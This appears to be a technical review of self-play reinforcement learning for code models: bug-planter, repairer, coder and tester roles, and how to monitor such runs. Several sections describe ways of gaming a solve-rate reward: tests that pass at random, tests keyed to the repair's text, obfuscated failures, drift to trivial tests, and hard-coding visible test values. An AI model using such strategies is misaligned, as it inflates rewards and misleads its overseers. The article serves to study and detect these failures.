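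The role that creates bugs loses 0.8 for a bug that is repaired in every attempt or in none. Otherwise, it earns more for harder bugs. The repairer earns +1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 otherwise, so the two roles push the solve rate in opposite directions.

Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained with the same settings on issues and tests that people had written or curated. The size of the gain seems to depend on scale. Liang and colleagues reran this method from 101 source tasks as the teacher-free baseline in their SWE-growth experiments, and the model gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

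### Solver feedback added almost nothing

Wei and colleagues then replaced the planter's reward with a simpler one that gives +1 if the bug passes the checks and −1 if it doesn't. The repair model did almost as well on average over 1,231 tasks. They estimate the noise in such comparisons at about two points on SWE-bench Verified, so using the solve rate in the reward could still help slightly.

They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy and gives the planter too little information about what made a bug hard. Noise alone seems an incomplete explanation. If two bugs have true solve rates of 0.4 and 0.6, eight attempts at each put them in the wrong order about one time in seven and tie them about as often, which leaves a usable signal. The bigger problem is probably that the planter can't easily learn from one number which of its many actions mattered. The checks also require a bug to span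 several files and break several tests, which already sets a minimum difficulty.

The planter's instructions mattered more than the solve rate. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the planter settled into trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and this version produced the weakest repair model of the three. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing that prompt with one to undo changes from the repository's history worked best.

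Both rewards in this experiment included the −1 for failing a check, and neither version let through a bug that failed one. Rewarding difficulty therefore added little to the checks and the penalty, but the penalty may still have been necessary.

### The bug-planter's best strategies

Wei and colleagues also argue that a very capable planter could earn its best possible reward while the repairer learns nothing.

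The first step is to find the solve rate that the reward favours. If a bug has a true chance p of repair on each of G attempts, the observed rate varies around p. Averaging the reward over that variation gives

R(p) = 1 − 1.8·[p + (1 − p)^G]

The last term is the risk that all G attempts fail and the planter is penalized for a promising hard bug. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best target, p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)). For eight attempts this is 0.26, close to the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give, and the planter then earns 0.37 on average. The target doesn't depend on the size of the penalty for extreme solve rates, but it does depend on the number of attempts, and falls to 0.17 with 16 attempts.

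A planter that can write tests could hit the target exactly by writing a test that passes at random with probability p*. The repairer can't influence the outcome, so this is a degenerate equilibrium. Running the test twice is a weak defence, because a test that passes 26 percent of the time gives the same result in both runs 62 percent of the time. Requiring repeatable results also fails if the test derives its "random" number from the text of the repaired code. The same code then always gets the same result, but each new repair still passes or fails at random. The planter can also exempt the original code so that it always passes.

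A planter that can't change the tests could put the random failure into the program and scramble the rest of the code so that nobody can find it. Wei and colleagues see no general way to rule this out for a planter that can write arbitrary code.

A simpler strategy is to vary difficulty in only one way. Their example is long multiplication, where a proposer can keep lengthening the numbers until the solver succeeds at the target rate, then lengthen them again whenever the solver improves, so the solver practises nothing else. In software, the planter could hide one type of bug under increasingly confusing code, or chain several moderate problems together.

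These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report their model using them. They still recommend grounding the planter in large and varied real code, and ending self-play before the planter moves far from simply following its instructions. In chess or Go, by contrast, longer self-play under the game's rules produces strong players.

A tester in a coder–tester game can write a version of the random test if its inputs can contain code. In the running example, it could write "[random.choice([1, 2, 3, 4])] gives 1". An input validator accepts this because every draw is a legal list. The reference solution passes the test one time in four, so a tester that keeps submitting it will eventually get it past a single check. After that, each correct candidate passes with probability 0.25, almost exactly the target. Requiring inputs to be literal values prevents this.

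### The solve-rate reward on the running example

The table shows Wei and colleagues' reward for the four tests and for test E, the misconceived version of B that only the two buggy candidates pass. The solve rate is the share of the eight candidates that pass each test. In the last two columns, a reference solution and an input validator reject C, D and E, and rejected tests earn 0 in one column and −1 in the other.

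| Test | Solve rate | Nothing refused | Refused tests earn 0 | Refused tests earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trivial) | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| B (discriminating) | 0.75 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| C (forbidden input) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| D (wrong answer) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| E ([-5, -2] gives 0) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 | −1 |

If no tests are rejected, the reward scores A and D low, because every solution passes one and no solution passes the other. But the test with the forbidden input scores higher than B, and E scores higher than both because its solve rate is almost exactly the reward's target. Training the coder on E makes the bug more common.

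For the first four tests alone, the GRPO advantages are the same as under UTRL's discrimination reward. Between solve rates of 0 and 1, the solve-rate reward is linear in the share of candidates that fail, and GRPO's rescaling removes differences in scale and offset between linear rewards. The penalty at a solve rate of 0 handles D as UTRL's reference solution does, without needing a reference. It can't do the same for E, because some candidates match E's wrong expected answer. Choi and colleagues' reward for planted bugs gives 1 for any intermediate solve rate, so it would score B, C and E equally.

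Scoring tests by solve rate creates a second problem. A valid test's solve rate can't fall below the share of correct candidates, which is 0.75 here. The reward peaks at a solve rate of 0.26, so once more than about a quarter of the candidates are correct, only an invalid test can reach the peak. This limit doesn't apply to the bug-planter, which sets the whole task and can make a valid bug as hard as needed.

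The fourth column shows how refusing tests can backfire. If a refused test earns 0, it scores higher than B, and a tester trained this way learns to write tests that the checks reject. This doesn't harm the coder, but soon leaves it with no tests to learn from. The reward for a refused test must be lower than the lowest reward for a valid test, as it is in Wei and colleagues' design. If refused tests earn −1 and the four original tests form one GRPO group, B's advantage is +1.65, and the advantages of A, C and D are all negative.

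### When everything admitted is valid

Even when a rule admits only valid tests, the reward determines which valid tests the tester learns to write. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues ran every test against the reference solution before passing it to the coder, but the weight on validity in the tester's reward still determined whether the tester learned to write useful tests or trivial ones, or trained unstably.

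Theorem proving is a cleaner case because its checker makes almost no mistakes. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every proof. For each statement the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a simpler related one. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, or zero if no attempt succeeded or the statement was among the easiest 30 percent of its batch.

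When the solve rate was the only reward, the proposer drifted to long, convoluted statements. More than 80 percent of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original statements. The compiler had verified every proof that the solver trained on, and it had more solvable statements to train on than before, but these did little to help with the original ones. Joining alternatives looks like a real example of the single difficulty setting that Wei and colleagues worry about.

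Bailey and colleagues address this by adding a third role, the guide, which is a frozen copy of the same model that scores each new statement for its simplicity and its relevance to the unproved one. The proposer's reward is the solve-rate reward multiplied by this score. With the guide, the drift stopped, and the estimated long-run share of statements proved rose from 65.5 to 67.1 percent. That gain is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which they say such estimates can vary, although the guided version was ahead throughout training. Freezing the proposer also prevented the drift, but it did worse than training the proposer on the solve rate alone, because the solver soon mastered everything a fixed proposer wrote. Feedback from the solver therefore helped, unlike in Wei and colleagues' ablation.

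Showing the proposer the unproved statements mattered more than the guide. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. The statements anchor the proposer, as real code changes anchor Wei and colleagues' bug-planter. Choi and colleagues penalised invalid bugs and kept them out of the fixer's training, but their generator still needed an anchor.

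Some designs use admission to training as the reward. The injector in SWE-growth earns reward only when its bug enters training, and it loses 1 for breaking the repository and 0.4 for a patch that runs but violates the editing rules. Liang and colleagues compared bugs from a trained injector with bugs from a frozen one. Among the bugs on which the student had mixed results, the teacher did better than the student on all nine from the trained injector, but on only six of ten from the frozen one. However, the share of bugs that the student repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7 to 24.0 percent, and GRPO cannot learn from those. The counts are small, but they suggest that this reward improved the useful bugs while producing more that were too easy.

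Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coder on fixed tests, without a tester, which let them compare the effect of better tests with that of a better reward. Replacing the tests in CodeContests+ with a more varied set designed to catch faulty programs raised the coder's LiveCodeBench score from 65.41 to 67.84. Their partial-credit reward added only another 0.55 points. Their validators had already removed many illegal inputs, so partial credit had fewer bad tests to compensate for.

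## Checking a training run for each failure

A rising coder reward is the number people look at first, and it fits both learning and collapse. Suppose a program earns 1 if it passes every generated test and 0 otherwise, and that correct programs always pass. If c is the share of candidates that are correct and m is the share of wrong candidates that get past the tests, the average reward is

c + (1 − c)m

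With c = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the reward is 0.6. It rises to 0.8 if the coder improves until c is 0.75, or if the coder stays the same and the tests weaken until m is 0.6. The reward curves look identical, and only running the tests on known wrong programs can distinguish the two cases.

A better coder can also have a lower reward. When Wang and colleagues added the Mistake Book to Code-A1, the coder's pass rate was at first lower than in the run without it, because the coder now also had to pass tests it had failed before. It still ended up the better coder. In their validity-only run, by contrast, trivial tests inflated the reward of a worse coder.

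A reward that averages several scores can hide a low pass rate. Li and colleagues trained a coder on tests from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward that averaged two formatting scores and the pass rate. The reward levelled off at around 0.7, but both formatting scores were already 1, so the pass rate was only about 0.1. They also treat a higher pass rate on ATGen's tests than on UTGen's as evidence that ATGen's tests teach more, although easier tests would produce the same curve. The coder trained on ATGen's tests also scored highest on two separate benchmarks, which is better evidence.

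### What weak tests did to one set of runs

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coder on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The reward quickly climbed to about 1 and the model barely changed. They sampled four programs per problem. If 95 percent of programs pass, all four pass in about 81 percent of groups, and those groups have no reward differences for GRPO to learn from.

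Themis aims to prevent two kinds of undeserved pass. A "false positive" is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a "slow positive" is a program that gives the right answers but is too slow for the problem's limits. Themis replaces the tests with inputs from a generator program, and a validator and a reference solution then check those inputs.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench (%) | Average of three benchmarks (%) |
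|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| KodCode, random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| KodCode, without easy or thinly tested problems | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| The filtered set with Themis tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |

The random and filtered sets contain different problems, so the reward of 1 may partly reflect easy problems that the model solved correctly. The last two rows isolate the tests better, and the gain there is 1.1 points. (Ye and colleagues write that the filtered run still fell short of the untrained model, but their averages put it half a point ahead.)

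TACO's original tests already caught 89.3 percent of the wrong programs tried, and Themis tests caught up to 95.6 percent. Coders trained on the Themis tests scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than coders trained on the original tests. One average is printed as 56.7, but the scores beside it average 53.9, so this range uses 53.9.

### What to fix before training

Set aside about 200 problems that neither model will train on. For each one, collect:

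- at least five correct programs by different authors;
- at least ten wrong programs that resemble real mistakes;
- a hidden test suite;
- an input validator.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) is a good model for such a panel. The paper ran ten correct human solutions to each Codeforces problem to confirm that their outputs matched, then collected 200 wrong submissions. It graded each wrong submission by which official test it failed, since later tests usually catch subtler errors. These grades can help detect a tester drifting toward easy tests, because it should stop catching subtle errors before obvious ones.

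The next check is to run every correct program on every hidden test. Official suites can fail it, as Wang, Liu and colleagues found for CodeContests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) sampled the same dataset and found that on 81 of 257 problems, the original tests rejected correct programs more than 5 percent of the time. That paper calls such rejections false positives, the reverse of how Ye and colleagues use the term, so it helps to check the definition before comparing rates.

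The last step is to measure the untrained coder and tester on the panel, and to write down the stopping thresholds before seeing any curves. The panel should stay out of both rewards, or the models will learn to satisfy it.

### What to log

| Failure | Number to watch | Real progress | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Share of proposed tests that the reference contradicts | Falls, and the tests still catch wrong programs | Stays high or rises |
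| Forbidden inputs | Share of inputs the validator rejects; share of accepted tests that an independent correct program fails | Both fall | Correct programs fail more accepted tests |
| Trivial tests | Share of known wrong programs caught | Holds or rises | Falls while the coder's reward rises |
| Overfitting | Pass rate on generated tests minus pass rate on hidden tests | Steady while both rise | Widens while the tests still catch known wrong programs |

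The first two shares, from the reference and the validator, require no extra computation, so they are worth logging at every step. Wrong answers should be counted before the system drops or corrects them, because the tests that reach the coder look clean however badly the tester is doing.

If the validator's rejection rate falls, the tester may have learned the constraints, or it may have found illegal inputs that the validator accepts. The correct programs help distinguish these cases because they can disagree with the reference on illegal inputs. If a tenth of correct programs behave differently from the reference on some illegal input, the chance that at least one disagrees is 41 percent with five programs and 65 percent with ten. A single illegal test may therefore go undetected, but a tester that writes many of them will soon be detected.

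Running the tester's suites on the panel, perhaps every 25 steps, measures the share of wrong programs caught. With a black-box tester, 200 suites of five tests against 15 programs take 15,000 runs, less than a fifth of the runs in one step of Code-A1. A white-box tester takes more compute because it has to read each wrong program and write tests for it. The measure should include only tests that all the correct programs pass. Otherwise, test D would count as catching every wrong program. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues report the share of correct programs accepted alongside the share of wrong ones rejected.

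Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, does not show whether the tests catch bugs. Test A can execute every line of a buggy largest-sum program without exposing the bug. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Meta in which many tests that engineers accepted added no coverage but caught more planted bugs. Bruches and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the text alone whether a test runs, adds coverage and catches more planted bugs. The model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. That may be accurate enough for sorting tests with little compute, but not for judging a training run.

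Lee and colleagues also measure what they call fidelity. They scored 128 programs per problem from four models with the generated tests and again with the ground-truth tests, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when both suites put the programs in the same order. Fidelity was 0.50 for the untrained tester and 0.74 for UTRL's. A tester trained to imitate ground-truth tests reached only 0.52, but using its tests to pick the best of 32 programs from an 8-billion-parameter coder gained 3.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the untrained tester's tests. So a suite can rank programs poorly overall and still contain a few tests that expose bad ones. Fidelity is worth logging alongside the share of wrong programs caught.

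A widening gap between pass rates on generated and hidden tests suggests overfitting. The gap need not start at zero, because hidden tests may be harder than generated ones. Another useful measure is the share of programs passing every generated test that fail a hidden one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise measures cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a coder that fails every visible test would otherwise appear perfectly honest. It also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove cheating, since an honest mistake looks the same.

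### A bug that looked like a bad equilibrium

Some alarming curves come from the training code. Allen and Stäblein, in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a Stanford course report from 2026, trained two copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. One copy proposed puzzles and the other solved them. If the solver succeeded on a share p of its attempts, the proposer earned

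max(0, 1 − 2.5·|p − 0.4|)

so it did best with puzzles that the solver got right 40 percent of the time. A brute-force program removed puzzles with no solution.

A rounding rule in the training code can make a run look as if the proposer has settled on tasks nobody can solve. Over 100 steps of one run, the logged solve rate averaged 0.05 and the proposer's reward averaged 0.023. The proposer wrote 16 puzzles per step, and the code rounded the number of solvable ones down to a multiple of eight. On 71 percent of steps fewer than eight were solvable, so the code discarded them all, and the proposer had a reward signal on only about 29 percent of steps.

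The average solve rate made the puzzles look much harder than they were, because the log recorded a rate of 0 for steps with no puzzles to solve. On steps that kept some puzzles, the rate was 0.17, so the puzzles were still too hard. A safeguard would have restored an earlier proposer if the share of well-formed proposals had dropped, but that share was 92 percent, and the safeguard didn't check whether any puzzles reached the solver.

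Allen and Stäblein fixed the bug by filling the batch with ordinary puzzles instead of discarding the proposed ones. Every step then had solvable proposals, the solve rate rose past the target, and the solver's reward peaked at 0.65, the highest in any of their two-model runs. The final results did not improve. The best saved model from the repaired run solved 45.5 percent of attempts on 50 held-out puzzles, compared with 51.5 percent for the run with the bug and 54.7 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of puzzles. These differences may be noise, since each method had one run and the test set was small, but they give no evidence that the lost rewards had been holding the solver back.

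The evaluation also had a fault. It capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and one model hit that cap before giving an answer in 269 of its 271 failed attempts.

The log of a coder–tester game should count the tests at every stage: proposed, readable, accepted by the validator, confirmed by the reference solution, and run against candidates. It should record a problem with no surviving tests as missing data, never as a pass rate of 0. Code-A1's log should also separate sandbox failures from failed candidates. If the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the programs, stays unresponsive after up to five attempts, Code-A1 gives the affected samples a reward of 0. This is safe because equal rewards produce no update, but in the log it looks like a group in which every candidate failed. The published script also ignores any error raised while loading the reference solution, so a broken reference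 could go unnoticed.

### An invented log

The numbers below are invented. The tester is black-box and earns half its reward for the share of its tests that are valid and half for the share that the coder fails. A test is valid if neither the reference nor the validator rejects it. The panel has 200 problems.

| | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder's pass rate on generated tests | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
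| Tester's reward | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Tests the reference contradicts (%) | 30 | 18 | 5 |
| Inputs the validator rejects (%) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Accepted tests that a correct program fails (%) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Known wrong programs caught (%) | 52 | 60 | 31 |
| Coder's own wrong programs caught (%) | 70 | 68 | 24 |
| Coder's pass rate on hidden tests | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Coder's groups with equal rewards (%) | 18 | 27 | 71 |

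Up to step 300, the coder improves at a constant rate and the tester keeps up with it. By then, the hidden pass rate has risen by 12 points and the tests catch more wrong programs than before. A plot of only the two rewards would suggest that this pattern continues after step 300.

After step 300, the tester drifts toward trivial tests. The coder's pass rate on generated tests rises by another 16 points, but its pass rate on hidden tests doesn't change, and the share of known wrong programs caught falls from 60 to 31 percent. With 200 problems, the sampling error on each share is at most about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the fall. The reference contradicts fewer tests because the tests have become easier to answer. The drift lowers the tester's reward by only 0.01, since it loses 0.08 for failures and gains 0.07 for validity.

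Forbidden inputs are not the cause, because correct programs fail fewer of the accepted tests than before. Overfitting could explain why the gap between generated and hidden tests grew from 0.10 to 0.27, but not the panel result, because the panel's programs were not produced by training against this tester. If the tests had still caught 60 percent of the panel's wrong programs but only 24 percent of the coder's own, the likely explanations would be that the coder had overfitted to the kinds of tests this tester writes or that its remaining mistakes were subtler.

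Equal rewards in 71 percent of groups don't prove a failure on their own, because a coder that solved every problem would also produce them. The hidden pass rate of 0.67 shows that this coder doesn't solve every problem. The later training gained nothing, so it makes sense to return to step 300 and find where the panel figure began to fall.

### What to read by hand

Random samples mostly contain ordinary tests, so read the cases where the checks disagree. Four groups are worth about 50 examples each:

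- tests that the reference contradicts but most of the other correct programs pass, which suggest a faulty reference;
- accepted tests that a correct program fails, which suggest a forbidden input or a problem with several right answers;
- programs that pass every generated test but fail a hidden one;
- the tests with the highest rewards.

The monitor in *Countdown-Code* checks programs for two signs of cheating: values copied from the visible tests into the code, and hard-coded return values that would not work on other inputs. Most of the other failures will be ordinary bugs, which are worth checking for a common feature, such as all involving longer lists.

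It helps to count faults by problem as well as by test. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out over repeated attempts. A fault on one problem in a hundred can look negligible in the average but still reward the same mistake every time training returns to that problem.

Some faults only show up when you read the problem statement next to the test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) studies SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks. In one example, a test relied on a private method and a private flag that were not in the task description, so it rejected correct repairs. In another, a repair ignored one of the function's arguments and passed every original test. For tasks of the first kind, the study either adds the missing requirement to the description or removes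 the task.

If a sample of 50 examples contains no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 6 percent. A sample of that size is large enough to spot a tester that has started exploiting something, but too small to certify a dataset.

### When to stop

A training run is worth pausing immediately if many problems have no surviving tests, the sandbox is failing, or correct programs begin to fail more of the accepted tests. The first two are usually caused by bugs in the training code. In the third case, each further step may push the coder away from correct programs.

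Another reason to pause is that the share of known wrong programs caught has fallen twice in a row, each time by more than the sampling error, even if the hidden pass rate is still rising. In the leak experiment of Pu and colleagues, held-out accuracy fell late and the average did not show the collapse, so it also helps to check the hidden results for each type of problem.

Recovered training curves are a poor reason to restart or keep a run. In Allen and Stäblein's repaired run, the solver's reward collapsed around step 56 and returned to its earlier level by step 85. But the model saved near step 99 succeeded on 36.2 percent of attempts at the held-out puzzles, down from 45.5 percent at step 40. Held-out scores are a better way to choose a checkpoint. The final evaluation then needs a separate set of problems, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky ones.

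A healthy run also plateaus eventually. If the hidden pass rate has been flat for several evaluations and the tests still catch most known wrong programs, the game is probably sound and the coder has learned what it can from these problems.

### Where the instruments fail

If the reference program is wrong, the share of tests it contradicts is misleading, because a test generator that makes the same mistake appears to improve. Checking the tests against other programs believed to be correct catches this, unless those programs came from the same source as the reference or were selected with the same incomplete tests.

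Hidden test suites also miss bugs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A bug that both the hidden and the generated tests miss creates no gap between the pass rates, so a wide gap is stronger evidence of a failure than a narrow gap is of its absence.

The panel of wrong programs has the same problem, because tests were used to identify those programs as wrong. A bug that the hidden suite can't detect will never appear in the panel, so the measured share of wrong programs caught will be too high. Contest submissions judged by a larger official suite reduce this bias, but they contain human mistakes, which may differ from a model's.

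Planted bugs are easier to collect, since the designer knows what changed, but they may differ from the bugs the coder writes itself. ATGen's tester learned less from deliberate bugs than from natural ones, and a tester could do well on a set of planted bugs while missing its coder's actual mistakes. Ye and colleagues had models of different sizes imitate programmers of different skill, which probably gives more natural mistakes than changing operators. They used such programs both to choose a smaller set of tests and to measure how many errors the tests catch. If they used the same programs for both, the 94.7 percent that the reduced suite caught is too high, and a designer should use separate programs for each step.

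The safest choice is a mixed panel of human submissions, planted bugs and wrong programs from the coder's earlier checkpoints, each scored separately. If the scores move together, the source of the bugs probably doesn't matter much. If only the score on the coder's own programs falls, scoring the tester on wrong programs from a coder that never trained against it can show whether learned habits are the cause.
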